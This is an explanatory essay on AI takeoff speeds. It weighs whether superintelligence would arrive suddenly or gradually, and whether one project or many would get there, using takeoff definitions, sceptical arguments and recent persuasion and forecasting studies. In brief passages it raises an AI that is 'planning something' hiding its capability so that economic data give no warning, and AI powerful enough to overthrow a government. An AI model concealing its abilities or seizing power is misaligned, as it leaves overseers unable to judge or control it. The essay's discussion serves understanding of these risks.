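# Whether AI crosses the intelligence gap with humans gradually or in a sudden jump

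## What the gap is and the four questions asked about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to far exceed human intelligence, and writers disagree about how that would happen. Some expect a sudden jump, in which one system passes human ability and within days or months is too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. Others expect many developers to reach that level in small steps over years or decades. Still others think it will never happen, or that intelligence can't go much higher than the human level.

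The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, held the best-known debate on the question in 2008. When it came out as an e-book, another economist, Bryan Caplan, responded on the website Econlib (2013). He agreed with Hanson that if a superintelligence did arrive, it would do so "in a gradual and decentralized manner", not in a sudden "foom" that gives the first mover a dramatic advantage. But he said he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. Caplan doubted it because he saw no tendency in smart creatures to make themselves smarter and because he thought self-reinforcing processes level off.

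Caplan and Hanson both reject the sudden jump, but they expect different futures. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Hanson's picture as something like the Industrial Revolution: people keep inventing things that help other people invent things, and after some decades the world has changed, though nobody can say exactly when. Caplan doesn't expect such a change, but he agrees with Hanson that it would be gradual.

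### Four questions

Caplan's short post touches on four separate questions:

1. Is there a large gap above human intelligence, that is, room for a mind to be far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work?
2. If there is room, can anything that people build get there?
3. If something does get there, how long does it take, and does it pass through the levels in between?
4. Does one project get there far ahead of everyone else, or do many get there together?

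The order of the questions matters because AI can cross the gap only if the gap exists, and the crossing can have a speed and a winner only if it happens. Someone who denies the gap, or denies that anything can cross it, may still have a hypothetical view about how a crossing would happen, as Caplan does. Believing that it would be gradual does not commit them to believing that it will happen. But someone who predicts that many firms will pass human level by small steps accepts that there is something above human level and that AI will reach it. That is a confident prediction of superintelligence, even if it sounds cautious next to Yudkowsky's.

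A little probability makes the point sharper. The chance of a sudden jump is a product:

P(jump) = P(gap exists) × P(crossing, given a gap) × P(sudden, given a crossing)

Two doubters who are both certain that the gap exists can give a sudden jump the same probability for different reasons. In an example with invented numbers, a Caplan-like doubter gives crossing a 10% chance, and a 40% chance of being sudden if it happens. A Hanson-like doubter puts these chances at 80% and 5%. Both therefore give a sudden jump a 4% chance. But the Caplan-like doubter gives a 90% chance to a future without superintelligence, while the Hanson-like doubter gives a 76% chance to superintelligence arriving without a jump. Ten years of steady progress by a dozen firms, with each year's systems a bit closer to the best human experts, would support the Hanson-like view and weaken the Caplan-like one.

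"I do not expect a sudden jump" is therefore ambiguous. The speaker may think that the best humans are already near the ceiling, that the ceiling is high but out of reach, or that machines will get there in forty years rather than four weeks. The speaker may even expect them to get there in four weeks, but by visible steps or with a dozen firms arriving in the same month. The comments under Caplan's post on Econlib include an example of this confusion. Eelco Hoogendoorn said he agreed with Caplan because the brain already works very efficiently and any attempt to surpass it would soon run into physical limits. But Caplan had doubted that superhuman intelligence would arrive at all, while Hoogendoorn expected it to arrive and denied only that much of an explosion would follow. He thought its arrival would be a historic moment, and that it would more likely come from an enlarged brain in a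 vat than from transistors.

The sentence can also be read as a claim about the economy rather than about intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND drafted by language models under human direction, describe "economic skeptics", who may well accept that highly capable AI is close but expect regulators, factories and office routines to slow its effects, so that the economy changes over decades. An economic skeptic can therefore believe in a jump in ability while denying one in the economy. Sarma and colleagues find that unclear definitions explain only some of the disagreement about advanced AI, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach different conclusions after agreeing on terms. Separating the four questions will therefore not end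 the disagreement, but it does show which question a given argument is about.

### The gap below human level and the gap above it

The gap has two parts. The lower gap runs from current AI to human level. The upper gap runs from human level to superintelligence, meaning a system or group of systems that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An argument about one gap may not apply to the other. Someone could believe that AI will match the best scientists within five years but that nothing can be much better than them, or that AI will take a century to reach human level and then only a week to reach superintelligence.

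Tom Davidson's model of AI progress gives numbers for both. His Open Philanthropy report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the main estimates as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and then less than a year to significantly superhuman AI. Most of the estimated time therefore falls in the lower gap. Reading the total of about four years as the time from human level to superintelligence would overstate that time by a factor of four or more.

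Some people think the upper gap needs no separate argument. A commenter called Carl replied to Caplan that if people develop human-level AI, they will have done it through research and development, and the same research, now helped by cheap and fast AI labour, only has to continue a bit further. This is a good reply to someone who treats human level as a natural stopping point. But it assumes that there is plenty of room above human level and that the work does not become much harder there, and someone sceptical about the upper gap will not accept either assumption.

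Human level is also a range. On most tasks it runs from what an ordinary person can do to what the best expert can do, and a system may take years to move through it. Forecasts of when AI will reach human level also depend on the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are old by now, but they are 69 years apart even though both milestones sound like "AI reaches human level". The later milestone requires employers to put the machines to work.

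The top of the upper gap is just as uncertain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a curve of machine intelligence that passes human level, then the combined capacity of human civilisation, and finally reaches what he called strong superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, sets out these stages. Outthinking all people together, with their libraries, laboratories and division of labour, may be a very long way beyond outthinking any one person.

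### Good's argument and the intelligence explosion

The idea that machines could cross the upper gap by designing better machines goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (the condition appears in Bookmate's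 excerpt of the passage but not in Gizmodo's shorter one).

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress that the loop may or may not cause. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a feedback loop too weak to count as an explosion. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The change saves them about 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement slightly faster. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which a system's own work, rather than the work of outsiders, drives most of its further improvement.

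Good's argument is about whether AI can cross the gap, and it leaves open how the crossing would happen. It begins with a machine that already far surpasses every human, and so has already crossed the lower gap and a good part of the upper gap. Good proposed that getting to that point would require people to understand the human brain, or human thought, better than they did. He did not say how long the explosion would take. Knowing that a machine can design a better one does not tell us how much better the new machine would be, or how many months the work would take. He also wrote of "the first" such machine without asking whether another laboratory would build a second a month later.

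### How authors measure takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, although authors define its start and end differently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* complains that people argue for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff but, when asked to define these terms, mean something quite different from what its author had supposed.

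Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use nearly the same start and end points but call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would therefore call both a six-month and a five-year takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow.

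The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of test, based on economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A "slow" takeoff therefore includes a period in which the world economy grows nearly seven times as fast as it does today. It is slow in the sense that people live through this period before the most extreme growth begins.

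In an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo applied the same rule to history. He looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier within four times that number. He found one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000. Another probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though the records for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's measure, so a takeoff can be "slow" in this sense and still transform society.

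Some curves that most people would call explosive also count as slow under this test. Suppose output follows the hyperbola c/(T − t), which goes to infinity at date T. Output doubles each time the remaining time halves, so with eight years left, the next three doublings take four years, two years and one year. The four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, as Christiano requires, even though output would reach a physically impossible infinity only eight years after the four-year doubling began. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, instead treats hyperbolic growth as a mathematical mark of *fast* takeoff.

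Measuring by output has another problem, which Yudkowsky raised against Christiano. Regulators may keep useful systems off the market, and an AI that is planning something may hide how capable it is. In either case, ability would climb while output barely changed, so economic data would give no warning. Measuring durations, as Bostrom does, avoids this problem but requires deciding when AI reached human level, which is no easier.

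| Author | Clock starts | Clock stops | "Fast" | "Slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 6* | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Near-human-level AI | AI far beyond humans in almost all areas, or doing almost all productive work | Days, weeks or months | Years or decades |
| Christiano | No fixed start | First one-year doubling of world output | No complete four-year doubling beforehand | A complete four-year doubling beforehand |
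| Davidson, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* | AI can do 20% of jobs by value | AI can do 100% of them | No label; estimate of about three years | No label |

None of these measures indicates when takeoff begins. Whether slow or fast, it could begin soon or far in the future. Christiano, for years the leading defender of slow takeoff, said in November 2026 that on the current trajectory there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

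### Speed, continuity and concentration

The phrase "sudden jump" conflates three properties of a crossing. Speed is how long the crossing takes. Continuity is whether progress passes through the intermediate levels or skips them. Concentration is whether one project or system passes human level far ahead of the rest (a local crossing) or many pass it together, each building on the others' advances (a decentralised crossing). In Caplan's phrase "gradual and decentralized", "decentralized" clearly refers to concentration, but "gradual" could mean slow, continuous, or both.

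Careful writers also combine the three. Christiano's 2018 article opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which he labels fast takeoff, with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. A wiki page, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, has separate columns for discontinuity and a single winner, but it explains discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, so it includes concentration. The model in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates the three more clearly, treating a rapid jump in capability, the growth rate of the economy afterwards, and the spread of ability among comparably powerful systems as distinct outputs.

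People most often confuse speed with continuity. Alexander compares Davidson's forecast, which is fast but continuous, to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart differ very little in height but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow. One discovery could lift AI overnight from the level of a competent graduate to well above any living scientist, with no level in between, and the remaining distance to superintelligence could then take fifty years.

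Continuity also depends on what one measures. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's side of the argument with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society. IQ grows at the same rate throughout, but the effects on society jump. A claim that progress will be continuous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity will change smoothly.

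On continuity and concentration, the wiki table lists one set of scenarios, Kokotajlo's, that has a single winner but no discontinuity. A project could turn a modest lead into a large one through steady improvement alone, if better AI helps it improve faster than its rivals can. A discontinuity can also leave nobody in front. If a university group published a breakthrough and fifty laboratories reproduced it within the month, ability would jump everywhere at once.

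Speed and concentration are also separate questions. A government that controlled all the advanced chips could take thirty years to bring AI from human level to superintelligence and still have no competitor, which would be a slow and local crossing. A crossing could also be fast and decentralised if the followers stayed close behind the leader. Speed's effect on concentration depends on lead time, the number of months a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. If the lead time is three months, a leader that takes a year to cross finishes when the followers are well into their own crossings, while a leader that takes two weeks finishes before anyone else begins. Speed therefore affects the odds of a single winner, but estimating those odds also requires a figure for the lead time.

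## Arguments that there is no large gap above human intelligence

Four well-known arguments deny, or nearly deny, that there is a large gap above human intelligence. David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything that can be explained, and Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has no single scale. François Chollet attributes problem-solving power to civilisation rather than to individual brains. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people with good tools are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks. Even if correct, most of these arguments allow for machines getting far ahead of people.

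### Universality and the faster mind

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that no thought is permanently beyond human understanding. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, so universal computers differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch holds that people are universal in a similar way, because they can create and understand any explanation that any mind could. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people can use computers of their own to make up the difference.

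The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from computers to people. A patient person with pencil and paper could carry out any program by hand, even a superintelligent one, without understanding it. Deutsch must therefore also claim that people can understand every explanation. The success of science is some evidence for this, but the record of science contains only problems that people managed to solve, so it could not include an explanation beyond our understanding.

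Following an explanation is also much easier than finding it. A good student can learn in a term a proof that took mathematicians three centuries to find. If people could understand every idea a machine produced, but would have needed ten thousand years to come up with them on their own, Deutsch's claim would be true and the machine would still be far ahead.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Deutsch's argument, if it works, rules out only quality superintelligence.

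AI could outcompete human researchers even if it never had a thought that a person could not have had. Suppose there were 10,000 copies of a mind exactly as good as a competent human researcher, each running 100 times faster. Each copy would do 100 years of thinking in a calendar year and could finish a five-year doctorate in about 18 days. Together the copies would do 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 years of thinking in a year. A company with a thousand human researchers would need a thousand years to do as much, even if its staff never slept.

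The example doesn't show that anyone could build such a mind or afford to run it. Results also wouldn't speed up as much as thinking does, because projects can involve waiting for the outside world, such as for cells to grow or a factory to deliver parts. If a project spends a share w of its time waiting and only the thinking gets 100 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (w + (1 − w)/100). That factor is about 9 when w is 10% and about 2 when w is 50%. Faster thinking would therefore give an enormous advantage in pure mathematics but a modest one in drug trials.

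Running 10,000 copies of one AI researcher does not necessarily produce 10,000 times as much useful work, because the copies have the same blind spots and may all make the same mistake. In a tournament in early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus pooled the predictions of AI forecasting bots and compared them with those of a team of professional human forecasters. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Beyond ten, the teams got worse as weaker bots joined. These were different bots of unequal skill, so the result may not apply to identical copies, but it is a reason not to assume that useful work grows in proportion to the number of copies.

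Some people also doubt that faster thinking can substitute for better thinking. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight. This is a fair objection in general, but Deutsch can't use it, because he thinks that people, unlike dogs, can reach any explanation given enough time. He should therefore expect a great deal from a mind that does a million years of human thinking in one year.

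### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that people picture a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He proposed a longer scale that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee. On this scale the village idiot and Einstein are very close together, because they have nearly the same brain, and there may be a lot of room above both. Bostrom used the same picture in *Superintelligence*. If it is accurate, an AI that has just reached the village idiot's level is already close to Einstein's.

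Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is a collection of many abilities and that each species or machine has its own mixture. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Without a single scale, Kelly concluded, "smarter than humans" has no meaning. In a public exchange with Scott Alexander in 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through people to AI. Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that this sense is precise enough for his argument.

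Kelly is right that one number can't capture a mind, but the gap above human intelligence doesn't depend on one. If a machine beats the best human at every kind of work, it is better than people however anyone weighs the different kinds. Kelly's squirrel example shows that some pairs of minds can't be ranked because each is better at something, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, which only requires a machine to be better than people at nearly everything.

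The objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence as a line. A system can be well above Einstein at one kind of work and below the village idiot at another, which a single point on a line can't represent. Such a system passes people in different subjects at different times, perhaps years apart. Kelly's argument therefore supports a gradual crossing better than it supports the absence of a gap.

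He also argued that intelligence must have a limit somewhere, and asked what evidence we have that the limit is not us. One reason to think it is higher is that the human brain evolved under tight constraints. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through a birth canal, and evolved before anyone had a use for quantum mechanics. Bostrom also suggested that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since we started one about as soon as we could. It would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to build computers were also about as intelligent as anything can be. Greater intelligence than ours is therefore probably possible, but we can't tell from this how much greater.

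### Intelligence in civilisation

Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras software library, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, by Crivello, quotes Chollet's own summary. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks that our environment, rather than our brains, currently limits our intelligence, and that human intelligence is largely outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a better brain by itself would not achieve much more than ours do.

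Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), observes that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. He takes this as strong evidence that a single brain can't do it.

The observation is true but shows very little. Nearly all of those billions lived before there were computers, and no one has single-handedly built a jet airliner either. If civilisations rather than individuals create such things, as Chollet says, the relevant question is whether a civilisation can design something smarter than a person. AI companies are part of a civilisation and train their systems on a large share of what it has written down. Chollet's argument works well against Good's picture of one machine redesigning itself in isolation, but poorly against the expectation that superintelligence will come from thousands of researchers and, later, from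 thousands of AI systems working with them.

His claim about the environment is a stronger argument against a large gap above human intelligence. If science is limited by a lack of better instruments and more experiments, a superb mind would spend most of its time waiting, as in the calculation above. But differences between minds still matter within the same environment. In 1905 thousands of physicists could read the same journals as Einstein, and only he published special relativity. Chollet could reply that Lorentz and Poincaré were close behind, so physics would have had the theory within a few years anyway. That is plausible for this one discovery, but a mind that was consistently a few years ahead in every subject would still be a very unusual competitor.

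In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet addressed whether anything can cross the gap. He accepted that self-improving systems exist but argued that bottlenecks prevent their improvement from becoming explosive.

### Headroom over people with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, though they hardly differ biologically. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

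In this comparison, people can never do worse than the AI if they may hand it any task and accept its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess the human member of such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The person then contributes nothing, so the fact that "people with AI" are as good as AI is not evidence of human ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, summarises the essay's position as saying that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", but the definition supports only the claim that it is meaningless.

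Narayanan and Kapoor also think chess is unusual because speed matters so much in it, while speed is irrelevant in most areas. They say many real tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the world is partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They make two testable predictions about such tasks: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

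### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford that first appeared in June. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had weeks to prepare.

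| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI, reread their old conversations, and see what the AI would have written in their place. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points on a like-for-like estimate, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant. The remaining lead was nearly as large as the coached debaters' lead over random members of the public, so there was considerable room to outperform the best people tested.

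Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6 points). The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

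This is a small version of the faster mind in the example above. The AI was no more persuasive than a debater when held to a debater's pace, and it won because it could go faster. This is consistent with Deutsch's view, but harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters outside areas like chess.

The study does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction, however, because agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment came closer by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often give to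 charity voluntarily. The experimenters also disabled copying and pasting to stop humans from using AI-written text, so the study does not show how a debater with an AI assistant would do.

The effects had also mostly faded by a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither group had a detectable effect on new donations. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the four experiments but not the follow-up. They have published their data and code, though not most of the transcripts.

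### Forecasting

The evidence on forecasting suggests that AI is tied with the best people and improving quickly. In the same early-2026 tournament, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to +2.37, so the humans won by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bot team's score was up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

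In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar results on its own benchmark. It found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on statistical extrapolation since.

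Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, discussing and revising their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

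Then on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the questions look only about four months ahead, which makes the result less decisive.

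*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, treats both of the essay's predictions as already false or soon to be. "Already" is too strong for the forecasting prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, and no result so far shows that it does. We would see a tie if people and AI had both reached the limit of irreducible error, but also if AI were on its way to surpassing people. If AI systems stayed level with superforecasters through 2027, despite much better underlying models, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor.

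One result supports these arguments. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters, human and AI, tested on ForecastBench by August beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests. Market prices may already be close to the best anyone can do, but correcting for so many tests also makes a small real advantage hard to detect. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That suggests some prices were badly wrong, although the return was one of the best in Kalshi's history and therefore not typical.

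Speed seems to explain much of AI's strength here too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, says AI's judgment is generally worse than people's. But it also says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If a week is 40 working hours, the model is about 80 times as fast.

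No essay title listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, through August 2026 indicates a reply about forecasting or persuasion. Narayanan has continued to defend the wider framework. In his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called it correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he argued that the many bottlenecks between AI's abilities and their effects will spread those effects over decades. That is the economic skeptic's position, and it could be right even if both of the 2025 predictions fail.

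### Mathematics

Irreducible error can't limit how far AI surpasses people in mathematics, because a proof doesn't depend on chance. *Telling the Future* gives AI's success with important open problems as a reason to take AI's reasoning more seriously. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from the unreleased model behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

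Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. This rules out gaps in the logic, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they care about. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even if a result is correct, we can't tell from it whether the model had ideas that no person could have had or only reached in weeks what mathematicians would have reached in decades.

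## Arguments that the gap cannot be crossed

A mind far better than the best human minds might be possible even if nobody can ever build one. Bryan Caplan took roughly this view in a 2013 Econlib post. He granted that we can imagine someone clever enough to make himself cleverer repeatedly. He gave two reasons for doubt, which need separate answers: clever creatures don't make themselves cleverer, and self-reinforcing processes level off.

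### Whether clever minds make themselves cleverer

Caplan's evidence was that adults with high IQs don't get smarter with age, even if they study intelligence for a living. If they can't make themselves smarter, he doubted that anyone could.

Some of Caplan's readers replied that people do make themselves cleverer, by learning how to study or by using pencil, paper and computers. Another commenter, jsalvatier, accepted that people don't, but said this was because they have no good way to change how their brains work, while an AI with access to its own source code would have one. jsalvatier's reply is better, because Caplan was talking mainly about IQ, and using a notebook doesn't raise anyone's IQ. A third commenter, Carl, pointed out that nobody carries all the gene variants that raise intelligence, and that someone who did would be much smarter than anyone ever observed. If so, people haven't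 reached a limit and stay as they are because they lack the tools to change.

The point about source code needs updating, because most of what a modern AI system can do depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody understands these well enough to improve them much by hand. But an AI can help with the research behind its successor by writing the training code or designing experiments. A laboratory can also train a hundred variants, keep the best one and copy it. A psychologist can do none of this with her own brain, so the difference between brains and software remains.

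Caplan's fallback was "I'll believe it when I see it." El Louadi (2025) updated this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writing that no AI had ever shown sustained self-improvement and that human researchers had made every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. He also noted that annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit.

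Caplan's claim about who does the research has quickly become dated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This is some of the evidence Caplan said he was waiting for, but people still supervised the work, so it doesn't show a machine improving itself unaided. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

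### Where a process levels off

Caplan is right that nothing real grows forever, but something can grow a great deal before it stops. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) describes a 1960 model that predicted world population would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100, nearly seven times the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900.

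To say that a process levels off is therefore not to say where. Suppose an AI starts at human level, which we can call 1, and the first round of improvement adds 0.1. Each later round adds a fixed fraction r of what the round before it added. The AI's level then approaches

1 + 0.1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the limit is 1.2, and the AI ends up only slightly above human level, but if r is 0.99, the limit is 11. The increases shrink in both cases, as Caplan says they should, so we can't tell from his premise which case we are in.

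Jsalvatier made this point without the algebra. He thought human intelligence was very inefficient and that a mind with a hundred times our speed or working memory was an obvious improvement to aim for. Carl added that technologies often stop improving only when they are far beyond anything in biology, with examples including fibre-optic cables and interplanetary spacecraft. Neither showed that intelligence has a high ceiling, but Caplan's conclusion depends on a low ceiling, and he gave no reason to expect one.

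### Thorstad on explosive growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gave the most careful version of the argument from slowing growth. He argues against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Its supporters usually imagine AI far beyond human level. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, considered a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

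Thorstad mainly objects that far surpassing human intelligence quickly would require extraordinary growth. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most supporters of the singularity hypothesis expect hyperbolic growth, which is faster still. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

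Thorstad thinks that such a claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, which would happen to an AI researcher too.
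- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** Self-improving AI would still have to wait for mines, power supplies and factories, just as a faster mind has to wait for its experiments.
- **Physical limits.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Computing power grows much faster than performance.** Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only in a straight line.

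Solid evidence on research productivity shows that progress gets more expensive, but it doesn't show that progress stops. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022 because companies kept spending more on research as the work got harder. Whether AI progress would slow therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, and AI systems that can do research would add to that effort.

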